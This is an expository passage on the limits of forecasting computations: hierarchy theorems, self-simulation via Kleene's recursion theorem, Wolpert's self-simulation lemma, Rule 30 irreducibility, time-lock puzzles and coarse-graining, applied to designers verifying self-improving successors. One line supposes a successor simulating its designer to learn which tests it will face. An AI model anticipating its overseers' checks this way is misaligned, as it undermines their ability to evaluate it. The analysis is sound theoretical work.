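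The same is true of any finite number of runs. Hartmanis and Stearns prove that if two sequences differ in only finitely many places, a machine can compute one within a given time bound if and only if a machine can compute the other within the same bound. The proof gives the machine a finite memory that holds the digits that differ. A forecaster can likewise store the answers for finitely many inputs and look them up.

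A table of stored answers can be useful if the same questions come up repeatedly, since a designer who has already run a successor on an input doesn't need to run it again. But the table soon becomes too large as inputs get longer. It is easy to store answers for all of the roughly one million 20-bit inputs, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs of 300 bits, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

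There is also no general way to tell which targets have fast forecasts. To prove this, Hartmanis and Stearns take a sequence that no machine can print within a time bound *T*, and any program that may or may not stop. They construct a machine that prints zeros while the program runs. If the program stops, the machine switches to the hard sequence at the same position.

If the program never stops, the output is all zeros, which is easy to compute. If it does stop, the output differs from the hard sequence in only finitely many places, so it is just as hard. A procedure that could always determine whether the output was easy to compute could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. A designer may still find a shortcut for a particular successor, or prove that it has none, but no method can determine for every successor whether a shortcut exists.

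### Problems that are hard on nearly every input

The programs in these proofs exist only to contradict other programs, but the difficulty of forecasting them can carry over to ordinary problems. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that one can translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a position in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, with suitably generalised rules, so that the answer depends on who can force a win. A fast method for judging every position on every size of board would therefore also solve the artificial problems quickly, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

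The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for ordinary chess. An 8-by-8 board has finitely many positions, so a large enough table could in principle store the answer for each. On larger boards, the theorem guarantees that hard positions exist, but not that they come up in normal play.

Under the ordinary hierarchy theorem, a machine that always obeys the smaller time bound must make mistakes, but a correct machine could still be fast on most inputs and slow on a few. A stronger, *almost-everywhere* hierarchy excludes this for the problems it constructs, because every correct machine exceeds the time bound on all but finitely many inputs. Geske, Huynh and Seiferas (1991) study such problems in *A note on almost-everywhere-complex sets and separating deterministic-time-complexity classes*.

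One can build such a problem with a procedure that starts from a numbered list of all machines. For each new input, the procedure searches a gradually lengthening part of the list, from the top, for the first machine that has not been crossed off and that answers within the time limit. It defines the correct answer as the opposite of that machine's answer, then crosses the machine off. If it finds no such machine, it defines the correct answer as 0.

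Suppose a machine that is always right about this problem were also fast on infinitely many inputs. Only finitely many machines come before it on the list, so after some point no more of them are crossed off. The next time it is fast, once the search is long enough to include it, it is the first remaining machine to answer in time, and the construction makes its answer wrong. This is a contradiction, so a machine that is always right can be fast on only finitely many inputs. The remaining difficulty is to keep track of the crossed-off machines without taking too many extra steps.

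This result is more useful to the sceptic than Lloyd's. It concerns one fixed target and shows that any method that forecasts the target correctly on every input can beat the smaller time bound on at most finitely many inputs. The theorem has to allow these exceptions because a forecaster can always store finitely many answers, and the exceptions might include every input anyone will use.

The constructed problem is still artificial, but *Almost every set in exponential time is P-bi-immune*, a paper that cites Geske and colleagues, makes a claim about typical problems. A problem is *P-bi-immune* if no polynomial-time method can pick out infinitely many inputs whose answer is always yes, or infinitely many whose answer is always no. "Almost every" means roughly that a problem chosen at random, within suitable computational limits, would have this property. Programs that people write for a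 purpose aren't chosen at random and often have structure that a forecaster can use, so the result doesn't show that a typical useful successor is hard to forecast.

Similar results exist for machines that can guess, which accept an input if any sequence of guesses leads them to accept. Geske proves an almost-everywhere hierarchy for the memory these machines use, with a gap as small as in the ordinary theorem. *Almost-everywhere complexity hierarchies for nondeterministic time* (Allender, Beigel and colleagues, 1993) proves one for their running time and shows that it is essentially the best possible using proofs that still work when every machine has the same oracle.

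### Can a forecast save a constant factor?

On multitape Turing machines, the time hierarchy theorem can't rule out a forecaster that takes a tenth of a particular target's steps. The linear speedup theorem provides one for any target that runs for much longer than it takes to read its input, but it saves steps only by making each step do more work.

In 1993, Neil Jones described computing models in which the speedup theorem fails. On these machines, there is a constant *c* such that, for every positive *d*, some problem can be solved in *c*·*d*·*n* steps but not in *d*·*n* steps. In *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*, Blass and Gurevich prove the same for random-access machines with the usual arithmetic and for abstract state machines, which can describe an algorithm at whatever level of detail suits it.

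Their proof again simulates a program and reverses its answer. The simulator takes at most a fixed number of steps, called the *lag factor*, for each step of the simulated program. The lag factor is the same for all programs that use the same basic operations, however many instructions they have. On ordinary Turing machines, a fixed universal machine's overhead depends on the simulated machine's symbols and rules, so this argument doesn't give a constant-factor gap there.

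Because a single step can involve a great deal of work, Blass and Gurevich assign each step an "honest time", the number of smaller steps needed to carry it out. Without such a rule, a forecaster could appear faster merely because its steps were larger.

In 2003 Amir Ben-Amram reduced the gap further for random-access machines and one of Jones's models. For time bounds that grow like *n* raised to a power greater than 1, increasing the time by any constant factor above 1 lets programs solve more problems. For example, there is a problem that a program can solve in 1.01·*n*² steps but that no program can solve in *n*² steps on every input. So no forecaster can save more than about 1 per cent of that program's steps on every run.

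Random-access machines are closer to real computers, so these results make the sceptic's claim more relevant to practical forecasting. No general method can forecast every target in a tenth of the target's steps, or even in 98 per cent of them. But a forecaster can still take only a tenth of the steps on many targets, and the constant-factor theorems don't determine how many.

### Forecasters that toss coins

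The diagonal argument is weaker against forecasters that use random numbers. A program that uses random numbers has a *clear answer* if it gives one particular answer with probability at least two thirds. A designer might accept a forecaster that is right with at least that probability on each target that has a clear answer, and that can output anything on the other targets.

Now suppose *D* swaps the forecaster's answers. If the forecaster outputs yes about *D* with probability 0.9, *D* outputs no with probability 0.9 and the forecast is wrong, as before. But if the forecaster outputs yes and no about *D* equally often, so does *D*. *D* then has no clear answer, and the forecaster only has to be right about programs that have one, so there is no contradiction.

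Attempts to prove a time hierarchy for coin-tossing machines run into the same problem. The machine with more time must have a clear answer on every input. If it simulates a program that gives each answer half the time and reverses the result, it will also give each answer half the time. Fortnow and Santhanam (2007), in a survey of time hierarchies, say that simulating and negating works well for ordinary time and space, but *semantic* classes need other methods. The machines in a semantic class must satisfy a condition on their behaviour, such as always having a clear answer.

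Complexity theorists have proved hierarchies for coin-tossing machines that receive a little *advice*, extra information that depends only on the length of the input. A single bit is enough for machines that may err in either direction. In *Hierarchies for Semantic Classes*, Fortnow, Santhanam and Trevisan prove hierarchies for all the common semantic time classes, including one for quantum computers, with advice of order log *n*·log log *n* bits. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 86 bits, ignoring constants. Without advice, there is no known hierarchy for coin-tossing machines comparable to the one for ordinary machines, but the lack of a proof does not give designers a fast coin-tossing forecaster.

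## Can a program simulate its own future?

A self-improving system might try to forecast its own run before it forecasts a successor's, for example to find out which rewrite it will accept. In *self-simulation*, a computation works out a state of the system carrying it out. To forecast its run this way, the program needs its own text, which is surprisingly easy to get, and enough steps to run it.

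### How a program obtains its own text

If a program stored a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. A program can avoid this by storing a description of only half of itself. Here is an example in English:

Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole line again exactly. They print the quoted words twice, first without quotation marks and then with them, which produces both halves of the line. The quoted words are a copy of only the words before them, so they don't have to contain another quotation. Programmers call a program of this kind a *quine*.

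John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which he began to design in the late 1940s, have the same two parts. One module builds a machine from a blueprint, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it. Zhang and colleagues point out that any function added to such a system has to appear twice, once in the working part and once in the description. Self-description therefore roughly doubles the length of the text but doesn't make it infinite.

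A program can print its own text, and Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* extends this from printing to any computation. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be a computation with two inputs. Then there is a program, with text *e*, that outputs *Q*(*x*, *e*) for every input *x* on which *Q*(*x*, *e*) has a result. For example, if *Q* counts the letters in *y*, the program outputs its own length, and if *Q* searches *y* for a particular instruction, the program searches its own text.

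Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows:

1. Take a program *t* that expects two inputs, and write *t*'s own text into it as the first input. Call the resulting text *S*(*t*). Producing it only involves editing text, so it always finishes.
2. Write a program that takes *t* and *x* and computes *Q*(*x*, *S*(*t*)). Call its text *k*.
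3. Let *e* be *S*(*k*), which is the program *k* with its own text already filled in as the first input.
4. Running *e* on *x* is the same as running *k* on *k* and *x*. By step 2, this gives *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)), which is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

The program *e* doesn't contain *e*. It contains *k*, and computes *e* from it by one round of editing.

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses the theorem to show that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. Svozil adds that the system still can't predict everything it will do, because no program can decide in general whether a program will stop.

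The theorem also doesn't show that a system could discover its own text by examining itself. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1995) credits von Neumann with the observation that an outside source can give a system its description, but the system cannot in general obtain one by self-inspection. A designer doesn't have this difficulty with a successor, because it wrote the successor's text.

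### Why a run doesn't fit inside itself

A program that stops after *T* steps cannot include a complete step-by-step simulation of its own run if simulating each step takes at least one step. The simulation alone would take at least *T* steps, and the program needs at least one more to fetch its text or use the result. The run would then take at least *T* + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes *T*.

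The recursion theorem still applies if *Q* is the instruction "simulate *y* until it stops". The program *e* that its proof constructs simulates a program that simulates a program, and so on forever. This isn't a contradiction, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that *e* will finish, and a run that never ends has no finite length.

A limit on the number of steps ends the regress. Suppose the program can run for a million steps and needs ten to simulate each step. It can simulate the first 100,000 steps of its own run. In those steps, the simulated copy simulates 10,000 steps of a second copy, which simulates 1,000 steps of a third. The fourth copy runs for 100 steps, the fifth for 10 and the sixth for one, which is too few to simulate a seventh.

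This count assumes that each copy starts simulating immediately. If every copy first needs 500 steps to assemble its text, the budget runs out while the fourth copy is still doing so.

The simulation also falls further behind as the run continues. When the program is at step 500,000, its simulation has only reached step 50,000. By the end of the run, the simulation has reached step 100,000, but the program could have saved its state when it passed that step, using far less computation.

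A program can also simulate itself in full on a smaller input. If it takes *n*² steps to process *n* items, it takes a million steps on 1,000 items and 10,000 steps on 100. With the same tenfold overhead, simulating the smaller run takes 100,000 steps, a tenth of what the main job takes. But this predicts only the smaller run. Wolpert makes this point about a universal machine that receives its own text together with another input. The machine computes what it would do if given only the other input, although it was given both.

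A program could also predict its output by running a different program that has the same output. Suppose a program sorts a million items by the slow method from the first section, which takes a trillion steps. It could begin by running the faster method, which takes about two billion, and would then have its output after about 0.2 per cent of the run. The inequality *T* ≥ *T* + 1 doesn't rule this out, because the program never simulates itself.

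### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

The physicist David Wolpert applies the recursion theorem to the *simulation hypothesis*, the idea that our universe is a computation running on somebody's computer. He asks whether that computer could be inside the universe it simulates. He released a preprint in 2024 and published the journal version in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025.

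He divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which is everything else. The "universe" can be an isolated region described in limited detail. A function *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*) gives the state of both parts at time Δ*t* if the environment starts in state *w* and the computer in state *n*. Time is measured in steps of the computer.

Wolpert makes two assumptions. The first, his version of the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, is that a Turing machine can compute *g*. The second is that the computer can run any program, starting with only the program loaded and reading its data from the environment afterwards. He doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either assumption.

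According to the *self-simulation lemma*, for every Δ*t* there is a program that always finishes and outputs the complete state of the universe at time Δ*t*, including the state of the computer running it. The same program works for any initial state of the environment.

The difficulty in proving this is that the input to *g* includes the program itself, so writing the computer's starting state into the program changes that state. For a fixed Δ*t*, the recursion theorem solves this problem by giving a program *n*\* that outputs *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*\*) on every input *w*. This program computes the future of a universe whose computer starts with *n*\*, so when it is loaded into the computer, it computes the future of its own universe.

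There is an algorithm that finds *n*\* from Δ*t* and the laws of the universe, but a different Δ*t* generally requires a different program.

Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes after the moment it is simulating. His definition of simulation requires the output to stay on the tape once the computer has finished. If the computer finished simulating the universe at time Δ*t* by Δ*t* itself, its tape at that time would hold a full description of the universe, including everything on the tape. Suppose the tape holds 1,000 symbols and the environment takes 200 to describe. The full description would then need at least 1,200 symbols, which is more than the tape holds.

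This argument is about the number of symbols, while *T* ≥ *T* + 1 is about the number of steps. Both apply only to complete descriptions. A self-simulation in Wolpert's sense therefore describes the past by the time it is ready, so it is useless as a forecast. But a one-bit forecast, such as whether the computer will have stopped by Δ*t*, would easily fit on the tape earlier.

### How long self-simulation takes

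One of Wolpert's examples needs very little simulation. The computer copies the starting state of its environment onto its tape, then only counts until Δ*t*. It then records its internal state at that moment and uses the copy to compute the environment's state at Δ*t*. It doesn't have to compute the tape's contents at Δ*t*, since those symbols are still there. Wolpert accepts that one might call this a mild form of "cheating".

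In another example, as soon as the computer finishes a description, it starts describing the universe as it was at that moment. If it finishes at times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, the tape at *t*₂ describes the universe at *t*₁, and the tape at *t*₃ describes the universe at *t*₂. It never describes the moments in between. Again, the computer keeps its old tape contents and adds to them, so it doesn't need to recompute its own steps.

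These examples show that the delay can come entirely from simulating the environment. Wolpert leaves open how small the ratio of the finishing time to Δ*t* can be, and how it depends on the laws of the universe and the size of the environment. He also doesn't estimate how much computation it takes to find *n*\*. The delay he proves could be a single step, so his result is much weaker than a claim that self-simulation must take, say, ten times as long as the run.

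He uses the lemma against an informal argument that each simulation inside a simulation must have a weaker computer than the one above it, until the last is too weak to simulate anything. If "weaker" means able to solve fewer problems even with unlimited time, the lemma refutes the argument, because the simulated computer is the same as the real one. But with a limited number of steps, the levels still run out. In the million-step example, the sixth copy runs the same program as the original but has time for only one step.

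### Predicting a choice and then changing it

The physicist Roger Penrose raised a related worry that, if the universe is deterministic and its laws are computable, a person could in principle calculate what they were about to do and then do something else. He suggested that non-computable laws would avoid the contradiction, though he wasn't entirely happy with this solution.

Calude and colleagues respond that the calculation can come too late. They define a universal predictor as a universal machine that can reproduce the output of any program on any machine, including its own programs, in fewer steps than the original takes. But for any output the predictor can produce, one of its programs already does so in the fewest steps possible on that machine, so it can't reproduce that program's output any faster. They conclude that every universal predictor is "too slow" for some of its own actions.

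The proof is correct, but its definition of prediction is very demanding, since the predictor must be faster than even the fastest program for each output. A trillion-step computation that ends in "yes" is not the fastest, because a program that prints a stored "yes" is faster, and the proof omits the steps needed to find that answer. The proof therefore shows that nobody can speed up a program that is already as fast as possible, but it has very little bearing on the programs a designer is likely to build.

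Calude and colleagues also describe short programs whose running times grow faster than any computable function of their length. These programs also produce outputs so long that even a predictor that already had the answer would take an enormous number of steps to print it.

According to notes taken by Rudy Rucker, the logician Kurt Gödel thought that a complete theory of a person's behaviour should be possible, but that no "mischievous person" would ever learn it, since such a person could act to make it false. He also thought that people who knew themselves completely could know what they would do and still do it freely, because they would have no reason to act against their own wishes.

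The brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that an outsider may be able to predict a choice when the person making it cannot. Suppose the outsider calculates the choice from the state of the person's brain. The forecast may be right as long as the person doesn't hear it. If she hears and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the outsider used. The outsider can therefore be right to believe the forecast even though the person choosing isn't obliged to accept it.

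With fast enough hardware, an outside program can finish simulating the target before the target stops. The outside program's steps aren't part of the target's run, so the inequality *T* ≥ *T* + 1 doesn't apply. If it then sends its forecast to the target, the target receives an input that the simulation didn't include.

Some forecasts remain correct after the target receives them. For example, if a target halves the number it receives and adds 10, a forecast of 20 is correct. If it just adds 1 to the number it receives, every forecast sent to it is wrong, as with the contrary programs in the hierarchy proofs.

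### When the target is a successor

A designer is outside its successor's run as long as it doesn't send the successor its forecast. In a simpler lemma that applies here, Wolpert shows that a universe containing a universal computer can simulate any other universe with computable laws. He does not prove a delay in this case. Simulation overhead and the hierarchy theorems still limit the designer, but self-reference does not.

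The regress returns if the successor also simulates its designer, for example to work out which tests the designer will use. Suppose the designer's run takes *D* steps and the successor's takes *S*. If the designer's run contains a complete simulation of the successor's, plus at least one more step, then *D* ≥ *S* + 1. If the successor's run likewise contains a complete simulation of the designer's, then *S* ≥ *D* + 1. Together these imply *D* ≥ *D* + 2, which is impossible, so at most one of them can simulate the other's whole run.

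Simulation overhead also limits how long each system in a series of successors can run. Suppose each system approves its successor only after simulating the successor's entire run, including any simulation the successor does of its own successor. If simulating one step takes ten steps, a designer with a million steps can approve a successor with at most 100,000, which can approve one with at most 10,000. The sixth successor has at most one step. Later generations could still have better methods or more knowledge, but each could run for at most a tenth as long as the one before. Self-improvement that uses more computation in each generation therefore can't rely on complete simulation.

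### Applying the theorem to language models

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to design a self-improving program that obtains its own text, simulates itself for up to *T* steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of its text. They limit the number of steps because their form of the theorem requires a function that finishes on every input. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if, like this program, it has a working part and a description from which it can recover the whole. They call this the *introspection threshold*, and say that crossing it wouldn't guarantee better performance.

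The theorem establishes that such a program exists, but the simulation would reveal less about the program than the word "introspection" suggests. If the program simulates before it evaluates, the simulation takes at least *T* steps. Its first *T* steps therefore all go into fetching its text and simulating, so the simulated copy never reaches the evaluation and modification that a self-improving system would most need to check. The program could give the copy a smaller limit or a separate test problem, but it would then be simulating a different run.

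Zhang and colleagues say that the theorem alone doesn't show that current language models lack this structure. They base their case against the models on architecture. There is no established evidence that deployed models can read and change their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, and a model has far too many weights to fit into the text it can read at once. Systems such as the Gödel Agent can rewrite the code around a model but leave the model unchanged.

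They also argue, less convincingly, that a model's self-description could only be approximate because weights are numbers and not symbols. A computer stores the weights as a finite string of bits and can copy it exactly. That string and the code that runs it together form a program, so the recursion theorem applies to them.

The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. A typical model with 100 billion weights performs very roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. If it had access to its weights and simulated itself in its chain of thought, writing one token for each operation, it would have to write about 200 billion tokens to simulate producing one. Starting a second copy on ordinary hardware would avoid this overhead, but that amounts to running the target.

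A model might instead predict its own behaviour without simulating it. Zhang and colleagues review conflicting evidence on whether models have any special access to themselves. In a 2025 study, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour in new cases better than another model trained to predict it. Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in 21 models' reports about their own language judgments and didn't find one. Even if the advantage is real, it only shows that a model has some information about itself that others lack. To show that the prediction takes less computation than the behaviour, an experiment would also have to measure the computation used for each.

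## When can the result of a computation be known without the steps?

A forecaster that doesn't imitate its target needs a shortcut, a way to get the result in far fewer steps than the target takes. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) suspects that many systems have no such shortcut, and calls these systems *computationally irreducible*. If he is right, the sceptic's second premise may hold for many programs that have no mechanism for contradicting a forecast.

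His main examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each consists of a row of black or white cells and a rule for computing the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell in row 0, the next four rows have 2, 2, 4 and 2 black cells. Computing row 1,048,576 (2²⁰) row by row takes about a trillion cell updates.

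We can find that row without running the updates, because Rule 90 is a version of Pascal's triangle. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it. Rule 90 performs the same addition but keeps only whether the sum is odd (black) or even (white). The black cells in row *n* therefore mark the odd binomial coefficients C(*n*, *r*), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*.

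By a theorem of Édouard Lucas, C(*n*, *r*) is odd exactly when *n*, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where *r* has a 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. C(13, 5) = 1,287 is odd because 5 is 0101, while C(13, 6) = 1,716 is even because 6 is 0110, which has a 1 where 13 has a 0. In binary, 2²⁰ is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so C(2²⁰, *r*) is odd only when *r* is 0 or 2²⁰. Row 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, therefore has exactly two black cells, one at each end.

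Rule 30 is simple to state. A cell takes the colour of its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. But when it starts from a single black cell, the column below that cell looks random. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing its *n*th cell takes at least on the order of *n* steps.

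Even a "yes" to the last question wouldn't show that a forecast must take as much computation as the run. Running the rule directly takes about *n*² updates. For the millionth cell, that is a trillion updates, so a method that took a million steps would still need far less computation. The question compares the forecast's steps with the number of rows, which is how many steps the automaton would take if it updated every cell in a row at once.

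Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but this has not been proved. He has searched for a shortcut with neural networks and statistical tests and found none. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* nevertheless presents the absence of a formula as a fact. Wolfram explains that a proof is hard to get because most known lower bounds on computation are little more than the time needed to read the input. The number one million has only 20 binary digits, so such an argument shows only that finding the millionth cell takes at least about 20 steps.

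The questions were still open in 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column cannot eventually stay one colour, but does not rule out any other repeating pattern. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that a cell is equally likely to be black or white if the first row is random, but this result does not cover a start from one black cell.

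Other parts of the same pattern do have shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) studies the diagonals parallel to the pattern's right edge, each of which repeats. The eighth diagonal repeats every 32 rows and starts with white. Since a million is a multiple of 32, the cell seven places in from the right edge of row 1,000,000 is white.

This doesn't give the centre column, because the centre cell of row *n* lies on diagonal *n* + 1. Every row needs a new formula, and Nersissian stresses that the work of constructing a formula is separate from the work of evaluating it. He also proves that the diagonals' periods grow without limit.

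### Attempts to define irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, try to define Wolfram's idea precisely. One early attempt compares the shortest program that prints row *n* with the shortest program that prints the number *n*. They reject it because a solid black bar that grows by one cell at each end would count as irreducible, although its length is obvious. Another measures how long the shortest program for row *n* takes to run. This fails for computations that answer yes or no, since a very short program can print either answer immediately.

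Under their final definition, an automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row *n*, for all *n*, also produces data along the way from which one can quickly recover each earlier row. They prove that no program can compute row *n* of such an automaton substantially faster than the best program that goes through all the rows. Adding the quick recoveries to any program that computes row *n* gives a program that goes through every row and takes hardly any longer, so the original can't have been much faster than the best row-by-row program.

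The theorem holds, but it mostly restates the definition. The theorem in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) is even closer to its definition. The paper defines an irreducible process as one that every algorithm needs at least proportional time to predict, and concludes that such a process has no significant shortcut. Neither theorem helps determine whether a particular program is irreducible.

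Zwirn and Delahaye leave this question open but list some computations that may have no shortcut, including Rule 30, the powers of 2 in decimal notation and the *n*th prime number. By their own theorem, at least two of these don't qualify. Writing out every power of 2 up to 2^1,000,000 takes about 150 billion digits. The last power has only 301,030 digits, and with fast multiplication a program can reach it through about twenty squarings, skipping nearly all the others. Mathematicians have also counted the primes below 10²⁵, about 1.8 × 10²³ of them, using methods that don't list them. The same methods can locate the *n*th prime without finding all the earlier ones.

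In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) acknowledges that a program computing a power of 3 can skip intermediate powers. He revises the definition of computational irreducibility and proposes new candidates for it. One takes the first *n* starting patterns in a list for Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, and counts how many are still alive after *n* steps. There seems to be no way to do this without testing each pattern, but he has no proof.

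### What the simulation theorems imply

Zwirn and Delahaye also cite general theorems about machines that simulate one another. A one-tape machine needs at most about the square of a multitape machine's steps to simulate it, so they conclude that "the best we can do is achieving quadratic savings in time". That limit applies to the savings from adding tapes. A better algorithm can save far more on the same machine. Lucas's test, for example, replaces a trillion updates with a comparison of 21 binary digits.

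They also prove that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² *n*. The printed proof loses a factor of log *n*, but choosing a slightly different function fixes this. Like the hierarchy theorems it relies on, the result only rules out a method that speeds up every program.

The count of *n*² steps for a cellular automaton leaves a similar gap. Zwirn is right that writing out the first *n* rows can take on the order of *n*² steps, since they contain about *n*² cells. But row *n* alone contains only 2*n* + 1 cells. For row 1,000,000, a faster method might therefore take anywhere between about two million and a trillion steps.

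### A search through small programs

One can study irreducibility without a proof by looking for shortcuts and counting how often the search succeeds. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, treat irreducibility as a claim about which shortcuts people know. They ran all of the nearly three million Turing machines with three states, two symbols and a one-sided tape on 21 inputs each. They stopped any run that hadn't finished after 1,000 steps.

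They then gave the results to a Mathematica function that looks for a formula behind a sequence of numbers. They used it to try to fill in the missing outputs, running times and memory use for 1,684 selected cases, and checked its answers against longer runs of up to two million steps. The function found no shortcut for eight cases, or 0.47 per cent. The longest of these took 894 million steps on one input.

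Most very small programs are easy to forecast from their behaviour on other inputs. A machine with three states has little room for complicated behaviour, so this may not hold for larger programs.

The eight failures don't prove irreducibility either. One of the sequences begins 21, 43, 1,367, 2,735, 1,398,111, 2,796,223. Every second number is one more than twice the number before it, so half the outputs can be calculated from the other half with almost no computation. The function didn't find this pattern because it searches for one formula that covers the whole sequence.

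A formula can also fit many values and then fail. In a sample of four-state machines, Zenil and colleagues found one whose first sixteen running times matched a formula. The formula gave 45,925 steps for the seventeenth, but the machine took 43,739.

### Shortcuts that depend on a secret

Computing 2¹⁰²⁴ takes 1,023 multiplications by repeated doubling but only ten by repeated squaring, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on. Wolfram points out that this shortcut works because multiplications can be grouped in any way, and that Rule 30 has no known equivalent property.

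Suppose a program starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the last result without doing the squarings. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 6 exponents when the divisor is 7 and every 10 when it is 11, so they repeat every 30 when it is 77. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, and 1,024 = 34 × 30 + 4, so the last result is the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.

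Anyone can factor 77, but no known method for an ordinary computer can factor a well-chosen number of several hundred digits in a reasonable time. In 1996, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this to design a *time-lock puzzle*, which keeps a message unreadable for roughly a chosen period:

1. The sender picks two large secret primes and multiplies them to get *N*.
2. The sender estimates how many squarings a solver can do per second and multiplies this by the desired delay, giving a number of squarings *t*.
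3. The sender encrypts the message and hides the key by adding to it the result of *t* squarings modulo *N*, that is, keeping only the remainder after division by *N* each time.
4. The sender uses the primes to get that result quickly, while the solver, who knows only *N*, has to do the squarings.

The LCS35 puzzle from the first section uses this design, with a 2,048-bit *N* and 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary processor, averaging about 720,000 squarings per second. Cryptophage, a group led by Simon Peffers, took two months. It used a reprogrammable chip with a faster squaring circuit designed by Erdinç Öztürk, and averaged about 15 million squarings per second.

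A single undetected mistake would have spoiled years of work, so Rivest's instructions included a check that Shamir had suggested. The solver picks a prime *c* of about 50 bits and does the squarings modulo *c* × *N* instead of *N*. Because *c* is prime, the solver can use the sender's shortcut to find what the remainder modulo *c* should be at any point in the chain. A different remainder means the chain contains an error. The solver can therefore forecast this small part of every number far in advance, but has no known shortcut for the rest.

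The puzzle's difficulty depends on the assumptions that factoring is hard and that a solver who can't factor *N* has to do the squarings one by one. Nobody has proved either assumption, and a large enough quantum computer could factor *N* quickly with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The evidence against a shortcut for repeated squaring, as for Rule 30, is that many capable people have looked for one without finding it.

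### Summaries that follow their own rule

Shamir's check works because the solver can compute the next remainder modulo *c* from the current one, without knowing the full number. Replacing a detailed state with a summary, such as a remainder, is called *coarse-graining*.

In general, let *A* be the rule that takes each state *x* to the next, and let *P*(*x*) be the summary of *x*. The summary follows a rule *B* of its own if

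*P*(*A*(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

Suppose a rule *B* updates a summary of a state without using the full state. Summarising and then applying *B* must give the same result as taking a full step and then summarising. No such *B* exists if two states have the same summary now but different summaries after one step. For example, the first digit of a number doesn't determine the first digit of its square. Both 12 and 19 begin with 1, but their squares, 144 and 361, begin with 1 and 3.

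In papers from 2004 and 2006, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for summaries of this kind in the elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells, replaced each block with a single cell, and ran the original rule *N* steps at a time. Over *N* steps, only a block's own cells and those of its two neighbours can affect it, so any rule for the summary needs only the usual three inputs.

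Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The rule produces an irregular pattern from a random start. A block of three cells is *solid* if all three are black. Under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells in the row above, so a block is solid only if all nine cells in that block and its two neighbouring blocks were black three rows earlier. The solid blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

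This forecast is exact for any number of steps, but it loses almost everything else about the pattern. In a random first row, one block in eight is solid, but three steps later only one in 512 is. The forecast soon becomes "not solid" nearly everywhere, which leaves seven of the eight ways to colour a block possible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. One of these is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so even a universal system can have large-scale features that are easy to predict. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions with black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that their computers were too limited to find coarse-grainings for these, since the number of possibilities grows very quickly with block size. Zwirn says that Rule 30 seems impossible to coarse-grain.

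Zenil and colleagues object that one can't know whether such predictions will keep working for every starting row and any number of steps without running the system on all of them. That is a fair worry about patterns that someone has only observed, but it doesn't apply to an exact coarse-graining. For Rule 146, the condition for exactness involves only nine cells at a time, so checking all 512 patterns of nine cells proves that it holds for every starting row.

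How much computation this saves depends on the new rule. With blocks of three cells, each row has a third as many cells and each step covers three of the original steps, so the coarse-grained run takes a ninth of the updates. The saving is much larger if the new rule has a shortcut, as Rule 128 does. After *m* steps of Rule 128, a block is solid if and only if it and the *m* blocks on each side were solid at the start.

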